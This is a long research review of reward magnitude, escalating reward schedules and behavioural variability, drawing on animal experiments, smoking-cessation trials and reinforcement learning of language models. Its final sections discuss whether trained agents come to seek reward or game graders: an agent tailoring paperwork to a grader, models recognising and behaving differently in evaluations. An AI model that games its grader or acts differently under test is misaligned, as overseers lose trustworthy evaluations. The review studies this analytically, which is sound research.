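Rewards can also make behaviour more varied if an animal has to vary to earn them. In *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, Nergaard and Holth (2020) discuss experiments by Page and Neuringer in which pigeons earned food only if a sequence of eight pecks differed from their most recent sequences. When each sequence had to differ from the last 25 instead of the last 5, the birds produced a greater number of different sequences.

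Page and Neuringer concluded that reward can strengthen variability itself, just as it can strengthen pressing harder or faster. Nergaard and Holth agree that these schedules produce variety but doubt this explanation. After a sequence earns food, it stops working for a while, so the bird has to use others until it works again. Rewarding individual sequences at some times and not others could therefore keep the bird's behaviour varied without the bird learning to be unpredictable.

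Nergaard and Holth point out that animals rewarded for varied behaviour repeat themselves more as they get closer to earning food, even though repetition makes them less likely to earn it. In an experiment by Cherot, Jones and Neuringer, animals received food only after completing four sufficiently varied sequences of responses. They varied their responses more in the first two sequences than in the last two. Doughty, Giorno and Miller found that this effect was stronger with larger rewards. A large reward for varied behaviour can therefore partly suppress the variation it is meant to encourage.

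### Exploring, exploiting and recent reward

An animal that has just earned a reward may also be more likely to stay with one option, so it is hard to tell whether the reward or staying with one option makes its behaviour less varied. Mueller, Giglio and colleagues (2025) separated these two influences in 32 mice in *Touchscreen Response Precision Is Sensitive to the Explore/Exploit Trade-off*. The mice chose between two large squares on a touchscreen, and each square's chance of giving a fixed amount of liquid food drifted between 20% and 90%. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate, from each mouse's sequence of choices, when it was exploring both squares and when it was exploiting one.

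Successive touches were closer together when a mouse was exploiting (committed to one option), even though a touch anywhere in a square counted equally. Touches also varied less just after a reward, whether the mouse was exploring or exploiting. The reward was always the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger one would reduce variation more.

### Entropy collapse in language models

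For a language model, entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\,\log \pi(v)$$

Here π(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, and researchers average the entropy *H* over the tokens in the model's answers. If *H* were zero, the model would always write the same thing. Entropy measures variety within an activity, as the spread of a pigeon's pecks does.

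Reinforcement learning often makes entropy fall sharply, which is known as entropy collapse. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found it consistently in runs without measures to prevent it. They trained 11 models from four families without a KL penalty, which would have kept the models closer to their starting behaviour. After 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the total, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

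They traced the fall to a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Suppose each training step changes the score θ of every action by a small amount Δθ. For a softmax policy, the change in entropy is then approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\, \Delta\theta_a\big)$$

The changes in score follow the advantages, so if the actions with positive advantages are already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls, whereas entropy rises if those actions are rare. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training, which explains why entropy kept falling.

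Suppose the travel agent books only 5% of hard trips when booking starts to earn more than stopping. The entropy of its choice rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit as it learns to book half of them, then falls back to 0.29 bits as it learns to book 95%. Increasing the reward for a rare action can therefore make behaviour more varied at first and less varied later.

The formula implies that if larger rewards double all the advantages and nothing normalises them, the same policy loses entropy about twice as fast. GRPO's normalisation removes much of this effect, so a larger reward need not speed up the loss of entropy.

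Behaviour that narrows during training is not always responding to what the reward favours, because other parts of the algorithm also affect entropy. PPO and GRPO, for example, limit changes in an action's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, even with random rewards, the limit on increases tends to lower entropy and the limit on decreases tends to raise it.

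### Whether better answers require less variety

Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to their results, *R* = −*a*e^*H* + *b*, in which a model gains performance *R* by losing entropy *H*, and performance reaches its ceiling when entropy reaches zero. To slow the loss of entropy, they limited updates on the tokens that contributed most to the covariance. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to their code, they report that a 32-billion-parameter model scored an average of 52.2 with one version of this method, compared with 45.8 with ordinary GRPO.

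Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model could improve without losing much entropy. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on mathematics, programming and following instructions. The table shows its average accuracy and how often at least one of 64 attempts was right.

| Training | Final entropy | Maths: average | Maths: any of 64 | Other tasks: any of 64 |
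|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| GRPO with a bonus to maintain entropy | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 51.1% |
| Positive advantages only | 0.01 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 52.5% |
| Negative advantages only | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 44.3% |

The model did as well at mathematics with the entropy bonus as with ordinary GRPO, which suggests that it did not have to give up variety to improve. But higher entropy was not always better, since training only on actions with negative advantages more than doubled entropy and gave the worst results on the other tasks.

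*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training runs, also reports that entropy alone did not show whether a run was going well. In some runs, low entropy coincided with the model concentrating on good answers. In another, entropy stayed high but accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. Restricting high-covariance updates slowed the collapse in entropy but did not always prevent it.

### The range of problems a model can solve

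Researchers use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, to measure how many problems a model can solve, since entropy doesn't measure this directly. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its pass@*k* on that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a model solves one problem on 50% of its attempts and another on 1%. After training, it solves the easier problem on 95% of its attempts and never solves the harder one. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but its average pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from 96% to 50%.

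Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that behaviour becomes less varied because rare correct solutions seldom appear in a model's training attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. Those groups produce no reward update, while training on other problems continues to change the shared parameters. The rare solution can disappear before it is rewarded often enough for the model to learn it.

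In Zhou's experiments on competition mathematics, models trained with ordinary GRPO stopped solving some problems that the original model had solved rarely but could usually solve given enough attempts. Zhou then applied GRPO only to problems the original model had solved at least once in eight attempts, and used a penalty on the rest to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Over three training runs, this version had higher single-attempt accuracy than ordinary GRPO and solved more problems when given many attempts.

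This narrowing does not always occur. Jin and colleagues found a small gain in mathematics at 64 attempts, from 68.4% to 71.3%. The fall on the other tasks came from instruction following, where the share solved at least once dropped from 80.5% to 70.4%, while programming improved from 30.2% to 34.6%. Some losses can also appear only with more than 64 attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models with 256 attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average share of problems solved by only 0.5 percentage points. In each of three rounds of a separate curriculum, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve, showed it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it with GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty. This raised the share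 solved by 9.8 points over the original models. The teacher supplied some of the new methods, so the gain doesn't show that reward alone broadens what a model can do, but it shows that training with rewards need not narrow it.

### Temporary and lasting narrowing

Strong reinforcement can make the behaviour of both pigeons and language models less varied, but the effect was easy to reverse in pigeons. A bird that pecked in a tight cluster at one colour spread out its pecks when the next colour signalled that food was unlikely. It had adjusted to the reward on offer and could still vary its pecking.

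A language model may not recover so easily, because it will rarely earn rewards for a solution that it almost never tries after training. Zhou expects that even making the model's choices more random would not bring such solutions back. If an engineer lowered the travel agent's task reward after training, the agent might return to its other booking websites, or it might use them too rarely to learn that they were worth using.

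The pigeon experiments compare large and small rewards directly. Most of these language-model experiments keep the reward fixed at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the models' outputs still become less varied as training continues.

One method Jin and colleagues tested comes closer to an escalating reward. They gave no weight to updates for actions with positive advantages in the first pass through the training data, then raised the weight in equal steps to its normal level in the last pass. Entropy rose at first, then fell as the weight increased. It ended at 0.05, compared with 0.02 under ordinary GRPO, and average accuracy in mathematics was almost the same. But the model trained with rising weights also received less positive reinforcement in total, so its higher entropy may have had nothing to do with the gradual increase.

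## Whether a gradual rise differs from a jump

Animals judge a reward partly by comparing it with earlier ones. A rat may run faster for a large reward if its earlier rewards were small than if they were all large, an effect called positive contrast. In negative contrast, a rat used to large rewards works less for a small one than a rat that has only had small ones. If a gradual rise in reward affects animals differently from a jump, contrast is a likely reason, because it depends on the rewards that came before the current one.

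### Rats that ran for more or less than before

In 1942, Leo Crespi had hungry rats run down an alley to a box of food, and gave different groups different amounts. Rats given 256 pellets, about a full day's ration, ran at slightly over a metre per second after 20 trials, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Crespi then gave all the rats 16 pellets. Those used to 256 slowed to below the usual speed for 16 pellets, and those used to a single pellet sped up to above it.

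Later experimenters found the slowing easier to repeat than the speeding up. Rabin (1975), in *Effects of varying sucrose reinforcers and amobarbital sodium on positive contrast*, points out that most experiments that did find the speeding up, including Crespi's, used rats that had already experienced the larger reward, so their extra speed might have come from relief at getting it back. Rabin therefore used rats that had never had the larger reward. In the main experiment, 48 rats each ran 60 times for either 20 or 200 licks of either weak or strong sugar water. All then ran 30 times for 200 licks of the strong solution. The three groups whose reward had improved ran faster than the group that had received that reward all along.

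The faster rats had received less sugar in total than the comparison group, and the final reward was the same for everyone, so their reward history must have made them faster. But a bigger improvement did not always produce a bigger effect. The contrast was strongest after an increase in licks alone and second strongest after an increase in both licks and strength. Rabin also reports that the contrast appeared just before the goal box on the first trial after the change, when the rats could not yet have tasted the new reward. If that means their first run after the change, the groups must already have differed for some other reason.

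Rabin also gave some rats amobarbital, a sedative. When their reward improved, they immediately drank faster, so they had noticed the change. But they did not run faster than sedated rats that had always received the best reward. Rabin concluded that positive contrast is an emotional reaction to the improvement. By 1982, when Charles Flaherty reviewed the evidence, positive contrast had become a reliable finding, although it appeared more readily in long alleys and when the delay before the reward was constant.

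### What adaptation predicts for a slow rise

One simple explanation of contrast is that an animal compares each reward with a running average of past rewards. Like the learned predictions described earlier, this average is far below the new reward after a jump but only slightly below it during a slow rise. The larger the gap, the better the new reward seems.

Animals may instead respond to the ratio between the new reward and the old one. *Scaling relative incentive value in consummatory behavior* (2006) reports that animals drank about as much after their sugar solution fell from 32% to 4% as after it fell from 16% to 2%. Both solutions became eight times weaker, although the first fall was twice as large in percentage points. If the same holds for increases, each equal step in a rising reward has less effect than the one before. Going from 1 to 2 doubles the reward, while going from 7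 to 8 raises it by about 14%. Together, the seven steps from 1 to 8 multiply the reward by eight, as a single jump would.

By either measure, a slow rise could have less effect than a jump if animals ignore small improvements. Its effect could also last longer, because the average lags behind the reward for as long as the reward rises, but this lag would usually be tiny. If the reward grows by 0.001 on each trial and the average moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward, the lag settles at 0.01.

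In all these cases, the effect should fade once the reward stops rising and the animal gets used to it. Adaptation therefore gives no reason to expect a slow rise to leave a stronger preference than a jump. It does predict a bad reaction if the large reward ends, whether the reward rose slowly or jumped. *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?* describes the standard test for this reaction, in which rats drink a 32% sugar solution for ten days and then a 4% solution for five. Experimenters track how far the rats' drinking falls and how it recovers, compared with rats that have had only the 4% solution.

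### Gradual changes in animal experiments

Gradual change can matter a great deal with punishment. Neal Miller reported in 1960 that rats kept running for food through strong electric shocks if the shocks had increased in small steps. The same shocks disrupted rats that received them suddenly. But the first group had also received more shocks by then, so their tolerance may have come from practice rather than from the gradual increase.

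Small steps don't always hide a change. Helen Daly reported in 1974 that gradual reductions in reward still frustrated rats. Repetition may matter too, because an escalating schedule changes the reward many times. Capaldi and Lynch found that rats in a runway showed negative contrast after a first fall in reward but not after a second. In experiments that measure drinking, though, negative contrast can recur many times.

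There is less evidence on rising rewards. Mazur and Logue gradually changed the delay of their pigeons' food, not its size, and Lenoir and colleagues raised rats' cocaine dose in steps but had no comparison group whose dose was raised all at once. Earlier rewards clearly affect how animals respond to a new one, but these experiments give no good reason to think raising a food or drug reward slowly makes it more dominant than raising it all at once.

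### Paying people not to smoke

The most direct tests in people come from programmes that pay smokers to abstain. Many of these start with a small payment and raise it each time a test shows the person has not smoked, so the reward itself grows, unlike in most experiments on escalating drug intake. Many also include a reset, which cuts the payment after a lapse, often to its starting level.

In a 1996 study of 60 smokers, Roll, Higgins and Badger compared rising payments with constant ones. Of the 18 people on rising pay who began to abstain, 14 kept it up, compared with 8 of 20 on constant pay. Counting the two people on rising pay who never began lowers that group's success rate from 78% to 70%, compared with 40% for constant pay.

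The groups differed in more than the slow rise. In *The effects of fixed versus escalating reinforcement schedules on smoking abstinence* (2015), Romanowich and Lamb point out that such studies were shorter than most clinical trials, and that people on rising pay had received larger rewards in the first week. Their 12-week trial of 146 smokers reversed this advantage. One group earned $5.00 for the first test they passed and $0.50 more for each one after that, while another earned $19.75 every time. Someone who passed all 60 tests would earn $1,185 on either schedule, but the first five would bring $98.75 on the constant schedule and $30 on the rising one.

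This design can separate the effect of rising payments from that of a high starting payment, but not from that of the threat of a reset. The table shows how much money a person on Romanowich and Lamb's schedule would lose by smoking once and then abstaining for the remaining tests. Without a reset, the person loses only the payment for that test. A full reset also returns the next payment to $5.00 and makes every later payment smaller than it would have been.

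| Test failed | Constant pay | Rising pay, no reset | Rising pay, full reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $19.75 | $5.00 | $34.50 |
| 10th | $19.75 | $9.50 | $259.50 |
| 30th | $19.75 | $19.50 | $469.50 |
| 50th | $19.75 | $29.50 | $279.50 |
| 60th | $19.75 | $34.50 | $34.50 |

Halfway through, a lapse costs nearly 24 times as much under rising payments with a reset as under constant payments, although the two payments are almost equal at that point. The cost later falls because fewer payments remain. A person might therefore stay abstinent to avoid losing that money, and constant payments with an equally large penalty might work just as well.

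Roll and Higgins (2000), in *A within-subject comparison of three different schedules of reinforcement of drug abstinence*, had the same smokers try constant pay, rising pay without a reset and rising pay with a reset. Rising pay with a reset sustained abstinence best, which suggests that the rise alone was not responsible for the benefit.

### Payments that shrink, and what happens afterwards

Another test compares rising rewards with falling ones. *Effects of escalating and descending schedules of incentives on cigarette smoking* reports an experiment with smokers who had no plans to quit in the next six months. Over 15 visits, some could earn rising payments and others falling ones. The largest possible payment was $100 for 39 of the smokers and $32 for the other 18.

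More people began to abstain from smoking when payments started large and shrank than when they started small and rose. People on shrinking payments also had more smoke-free visits during the first five visits that counted, but this lead did not last. Whether payments rose or shrank, a higher proportion of people began to abstain when the largest payment was $100. A small first payment thus seems to make people less likely to start. Rising payments may suit people who have already decided to quit, since they need less persuasion to begin and have more to gain by continuing.

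A Swiss trial led by Jean-François Etter used rising payments to reward sustained abstinence rather than first attempts, according to its protocol, *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in low-income smokers*. Participants could earn 100, 150, 200, 300, 350 and 400 francs at six checks over six months, or 1,500 francs in all. After a lapse, the next payment went back only to the last amount the person had earned. Someone who failed just the fourth check would earn 200 francs at the fifth and 300 at the sixth, for a total of 950 francs, compared with 700 if the payments had reset to 100.

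According to the American College of Cardiology's *Can Incentive Payments Help Smokers Quit?* (2016), the trial assigned 401 people to the payments and 404 to a control group. About a third of those offered payments stopped smoking for six months, and the last payment came at the end of that period. In the paid group, 9.5% stayed abstinent throughout the following year, compared with 3.7% of the control group, so much of the effect had gone, but not all. 2 Minute Medicine's *Financial incentives may be a viable option to promote smoking cessation* reports that in another trial, with disadvantaged smokers, payments increased quitting through week 12 but made no difference at week 26.

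Both trials compared payments with no payments, so they can't show whether a gradual rise makes abstinence last longer after the money stops. They show that a large reward can control behaviour for months without creating a lasting habit in most people. The evidence that rising pay has an effect is stronger in people than in animals, but the best-supported part is the benefit of a reset, which is missing when designers raise an agent's reward on a timetable regardless of what the agent does.

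### When order makes no difference to a learner

For a simple learning algorithm, we can calculate whether the order of rewards matters. Suppose the travel agent faces only hard trips, and let *d* be its score for booking minus its score for stopping. With the softmax policy described earlier, if *p* is the probability of booking and *g* is the reward for booking minus the reward for stopping, each average update changes *d* by 2α*p*(1 − *p*)*g*. For small steps, adding up these changes gives

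$$d + \frac{e^{d}-e^{-d}}{2} = C + \alpha \sum g$$

where *C* depends only on the agent's starting policy. The left side always grows as *d* grows, so the final policy depends on the sum of the reward gaps and not on their order.

The table applies this to five of the schedules from the start of the report. The agent initially books 20% of hard trips, meets 1,000 hard trips in each of the eight stages, and has a step size α of 0.001. The last column repeats the calculation with GRPO's normalisation, assuming each group contains many attempts.

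| Schedule | Sum of stage gaps | Final booking rate, no normalisation | Final booking rate, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 20 | 96% | 93% |
| Shuffled | 20 | 96% | 93% |
| Jump | 20 | 96% | 20% |
| Constant, middling | 20 | 96% | 98% |
| Constant, high | 48 | 99% | 98% |

Without normalisation, the four schedules with the same total reward on offer produce the same agent. With GRPO, the gradual schedule leads to far more booking than the jump, but so does the shuffled one. GRPO's update depends here only on which action earned more. Under the jump schedule, stopping earns more for four stages and booking earns more for the other four, so the agent ends where it began. Under the gradual and shuffled schedules, stopping earns more in one stage and booking in six. The difference between the gradual and jump schedules therefore comes from how long each action was the better one. An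 experiment without the shuffled schedule could mistake this for an effect of slow change itself.

Order can matter in a real training run because the agent learns from a limited number of attempts. After the first four stages of the jump schedule, GRPO would have cut booking to about 3% of hard trips. At that rate, 78% of groups of eight attempts would contain no booking, so the agent would learn nothing from them about the new reward for booking. A gradual schedule would start to favour booking before it became so rare. In this case a slow rise could help establish a goal, but so would any schedule that raised the reward early enough.

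### Sudden and smooth changes in ToolRL

Qian and colleagues' experiment on tool-using language models is the closest practical test of this. They reasoned that models should learn the correct format first, because it is easier, and then focus on making correct tool calls. In the sudden version, the correctness reward ranged from −1 to 1 and the format reward from 0 to 1 for the first 30 training steps. The correctness range then widened to between −3 and 3, and the format range shrank to between 0 and 0.5. In the smooth version, both rewards started with a range of −2 to 2. Over training, the correctness range widened steadily to between −3 and 3, and the format range narrowed to between −1 and 1.

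They also tested two constant schedules. The table gives the width of the correctness range relative to the format range and each model's overall accuracy on a tool-use benchmark.

| Schedule | Correctness range relative to format | Qwen, 1.5B | Qwen, 3B | Llama, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, original | 6 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Constant, narrower | 2 | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Sudden change | 2, then 12 | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
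| Smooth change | 1, rising to 3 | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

The results from the constant schedules cast doubt on the conclusion that abrupt changes do harm. The original constant schedule scored only about one point below the smooth schedule on average, and slightly above it with the smallest model, so a model could do well without a gradual change. The narrower constant schedule scored only about one point above the sudden schedule, so a model could also do badly without a sudden change.

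For the smallest model, much of the difference came from recognising when none of the available tools suited the request. It did so 57% of the time after the smooth schedule and 11% after the sudden one, although it scored about 78% on a basic test of tool calls under all four schedules. The gap was almost as large between the two constant schedules, at 56% for the original and 16% for the narrower one. Some feature of the narrower and sudden schedules made the model call tools indiscriminately, but a sudden change can't explain both results because the narrower schedule was constant.

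GRPO's normalisation is another reason for doubt. Qian and colleagues switched the rewards after 30 steps because the models had usually made most of their progress on format by then. When all four answers to a prompt have the right format, they earn the same format reward, and GRPO cancels any change in the size of the correctness reward. For those prompts, neither a sudden nor a smooth increase would have affected training. The schedules may therefore have differed mainly in their early steps. Alternatively, the scores may partly reflect chance, since Qian and colleagues give only one score for each model and schedule. A better test would start and end both schedules with the same rewards, match the totals and repeat each run several times.

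### Raising the requirement and adding rewards in stages

Qian and colleagues also tried raising a requirement gradually while keeping the reward the same size. They rewarded models for writing longer reasoning before a tool call, up to a target length of 512. In a second version, the target doubled over the course of training.

| Model | No length reward | Constant target | Rising target |
|---|---|---|---|
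| Qwen, 1.5B | 46.2% | 33.2% | 28.5% |
| Qwen, 3B | 53.0% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama, 3B | 44.1% | 45.0% | 43.2% |

With the rising target, reasoning length grew more steadily, but all three models were less accurate than with a constant target. A gradual schedule can't fix a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour. In the smallest model, the length reward clearly crowded out the pursuit of accuracy, which fell by 13 points even with a constant target.

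Other training methods change which rewards an agent receives. In *From Sparse to Dense* (2025), Park and colleagues first rewarded agents only for reaching a goal (a sparse reward), and later also for making progress toward it (a dense reward). The approach was inspired by toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue goals more directly. Agents that moved from sparse to dense rewards learned better than agents given only one kind of reward or the opposite order.

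The added rewards followed a formula that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher closer to the goal. Moving from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the agent's discount on later rewards. If an agent moves forward and then back, it loses what it gained. When every attempt ends at a potential of zero, the discounted extras add up to the same total whatever the agent does. They therefore help the agent find the goal without making that goal worth more than any other. Park and colleagues found that the order of training matters, but the change adds more frequent rewards instead of raising the size of one, and a switch from sparse to dense can happen all at once.

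*Sample-Efficient Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag et al., 2024) tested a two-stage curriculum on simulated robots that had to reach a destination while respecting constraints on how they moved. The robots trained first on part of the reward and then on all of it. The paper reports that they completed more tasks and earned more of the full reward than robots trained by the methods used for comparison. Learning one goal first evidently did not stop the robots from taking account of others later. If the travel agent learned to make bookings before it had a spending limit, it might still learn to respect one if the reward for doing so was large enough.

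None of these experiments isolates the effect of raising one reward slowly, and in the simple learner above, that effect is zero. For trained agents, there is better evidence that the outcome depends on which action earns more, how long it earns more, and whether the agent tries it often enough to learn from it.

### Growing targets and later learning

A rising reward might also leave a neural network less able to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. This mainly concerns algorithms such as PPO, in which a network learns to predict value. These values grow with the reward and can be much larger than it. If an agent earns a reward at every step and discounts the future by 1% per step, raising the reward from 1 to 8 raises the value from 100 to 800.

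In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), Lyle and colleagues trained networks to predict numbers with a constant added, then tested how well the networks learned a new task. Networks that had learned to predict larger numbers had more difficulty with the new task.

Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. A large prediction error can produce an update so big that a unit's input becomes negative in every situation. The unit then always outputs zero and receives no further updates of its own, which leaves the network with fewer units to learn with.

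Growing weights can also slow learning. Suppose a layer's output is normalised so that doubling all its weights leaves the output unchanged. After doubling, a small change to a weight has half as much effect on the output, so ordinary gradient updates are half as large. Relative to the doubled weights, each update is a quarter as large as before. The network can still learn, but a step size that worked before may now be too small.

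A jump in reward from 1 to 8 produces a much larger first error than a gradual rise, so it is more likely to make units inactive. A gradual rise changes the targets over a longer period, and repeatedly fitting new targets can itself reduce plasticity. Both end with the same large targets, so both can leave the network with large weights. PopArt reduces this problem by normalising the targets, and GRPO avoids this form of the problem because it has no value network.

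Loss of plasticity could be mistaken for a dominant goal. If designers lowered the travel agent's task reward back to 1 and the agent kept overspending, it might still be putting bookings first, or its network might be slow to learn anything new. To find out which, they could train the agent on an unrelated task, such as sorting receipts, and compare its progress with that of an agent whose task reward had never risen.

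## From dominant behaviour to dominant goals

By the end of training, the travel agent books on nearly every hard trip, but this high choice share doesn't show why it books. It might be following a routine, such as pressing the purchase button whenever a page shows a fare. It might want travellers to have tickets, or it might want a high score from the grader, the program that assigns its reward. In training, the routine produces tickets and tickets produce a high score, so all three kinds of agent behave alike.

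*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two systems that gave the right outputs on their training cases for the wrong reason. A game-playing agent earned its reward by collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. A program for detecting pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them instead of the signs of disease.

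### Tests that separate the goals

An experimenter can tell the three agents apart by switching off learning and then changing the circumstances. The agent has to receive information about the change, because an unannounced change in reward can't affect an agent that has stopped learning.

| Test | Follows the purchase routine | Wants travellers to have tickets | Wants a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
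| Bookings no longer earn anything | Keeps booking | Keeps booking | Has no reason to book |
| Unpaid drafts earn the reward instead of bookings | Keeps booking | Keeps booking | Saves drafts |
| A new job by telephone, with a spending limit and no scoring | Has no routine to follow | Books over the limit | Has no reason to overspend |

An agent that stops booking when the reward disappears might be confused by the news, whereas one that switches to saving drafts is clearly pursuing the score. Only the telephone job distinguishes following the booking routine from having the goal of getting tickets, and it also puts that goal in conflict with the older goal of staying within the limit.

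Some of the animal experiments used tests like these. Rats kept choosing water when they were no longer thirsty, which showed a habit. The attraction to the shock rod mostly vanished when the laser stayed off, which showed a temporary brain state more than a lasting goal. The experimenters interpreted this state as incentive salience.

A language model's goals are also hard to infer from its behaviour because the model may recognise a test and behave accordingly. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. According to an interview summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of the research organisation Apollo Research thinks current models mostly seek reward or the grader's approval and are not plotting towards a persistent goal. The summary adds that a model with such a goal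 could in principle look the same as one that was just gaming a test.

### Reward as something that strengthens computations

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that we shouldn't expect reward to become an agent's goal by default. The learning algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations may have nothing to do with reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a robot that has learned to reach out whenever its trash detector responds near the centre of its view. Rewarding the robot for collecting trash strengthens this pattern even if the robot has no concept of reward.

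On this view, the size of a reward sets the strength of an update. Without normalisation, a task reward of 8 strengthens the travel agent's booking computations more than a reward of 1 does, but the agent doesn't thereby learn that bookings are worth 8. If the agent booked in response to the purchase button, the larger reward strengthens that response more. Whether the agent later ignores a spending limit in a new job depends on which computations training strengthened, which we can't infer from the reward's magnitude alone.

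Turner also points to people, who learn from rewards in the brain but don't simply try to maximise them. Critics answer that a human brain contains much besides reward learning, so people are weak evidence about an agent trained purely to score well. Byrnes, another alignment researcher, takes a middle position, arguing that the brain's reward function strongly influences what people end up wanting, but that an agent trained by reward won't necessarily try to maximise it.

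### Why an agent might come to seek reward

Other researchers expect capable agents to learn to seek reward itself, because pursuing any other goal will sometimes earn less of it. Suppose the travel agent's grader wrongly rejects one genuine booking in 100. An agent that wants travellers to have tickets loses the reward on those trips, while an agent that thinks about the grader could notice what it will reject and adjust the paperwork. With a task reward of 8, the first agent averages 7.92 a trip and the second averages 8. Training favours the second agent for as long as this gap remains.

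A small gap may not decide the outcome. Thinking about the grader takes time, and designers often penalise long answers. If the extra reasoning costs 0.05 a trip, the balance depends on the task reward:

| Task reward | Gain from thinking about the grader | Cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.05 | +0.03 |

Here, training discourages reward-seeking while the task reward is below 5 and encourages it above 5, so an escalating reward changes which kind of agent training favours. GRPO's normalisation would change the speed of this process but not its direction. A sudden jump to 8 would cross the same threshold, so the change is caused by the size the reward reaches, not by how gradually it increases.

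### How traits spread in training

Biologists have an equation for how a trait spreads through a population when selection favours something correlated with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes reinforcement learning. Let *s* be a score for how strongly an output shows some trait, and *T* the average of *s* over everything the model might write. Let ω be an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

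$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

If outputs with the trait tend to become more likely, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads, even if it is not part of the reward function. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. The equation has a second term for traits measured inside the network, because an update can change how strongly the network shows such a trait even when the output stays the same. That term is zero for a trait that depends only on the prompt and the output.

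We can use the equation to see what reward magnitude does. Say the travel agent reasons about its grader on half its trips and finishes 80% of those bookings, compared with 60% of the others. In a simple update, each output's probability rises by 10% for every point by which its reward beats the average, and falls in the same way below it. After one update, the share of trips with reasoning about the grader, which started at 50%, is:

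| Update | Task reward of 1 | Task reward of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 50.5% | 54.0% |
| With rewards normalised | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Without normalisation, if the reasoning made no difference to success | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A larger reward can speed up the spread of a trait that already helps to earn it. If the trait doesn't affect success, the average effect on its spread is zero at any reward size. With small updates and no normalisation, raising the reward slowly has no effect beyond that of a shuffled schedule with the same total reward.

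Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a policy small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and they varied how strongly a separate trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait could not spread if none of the available actions showed it, however useful it might have been.

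Soubki and colleagues then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The model was rewarded only for correct answers, so deferring to the suggestion helped only when suggestions were usually right. To measure deference, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong suggestions and recorded how much each suggestion shifted its answers. In three runs of 100 updates for each condition, the changes predicted by the equation closely matched those measured. They varied how useful deference was, but did not vary the size of the reward.

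### Varied training and general strategies

The equation describes how a trait spreads once it correlates with reward, but not which traits will correlate with it. The post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge the more varied the training is.

The mathematical model divides an agent's attempts into those that use reasoning about reward and those that use a local skill, such as knowing one airline's booking form. Both approaches can eventually reach perfect performance, and each improves faster the more the agent uses it. With just one task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it works better from the start and the local skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking improves quickly enough to catch up.

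Adding tasks changes the balance because some lessons carry over between tasks more than others. Suppose an agent trains on 101 kinds of booking job. A lesson about satisfying graders in one job might count for a tenth as much in each of the others, while a lesson about one booking form might count for only a hundredth. If these transfers simply add up, the agent learns about graders 11 times as fast as it would from one job, but about each form only twice as fast. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more task variety it needed to take over, and this relationship was almost a straight line on logarithmic scales.

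This is still a hypothesis about training. In the model, improving at the task directly doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward, an assumption the post calls probably unrealistic. One reader pointed out that if reasoning about reward works only by drawing on the local skill, an agent might do better by improving that skill and skipping the extra reasoning. Another noted that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking, so varied training might favour honest general skills just as much.

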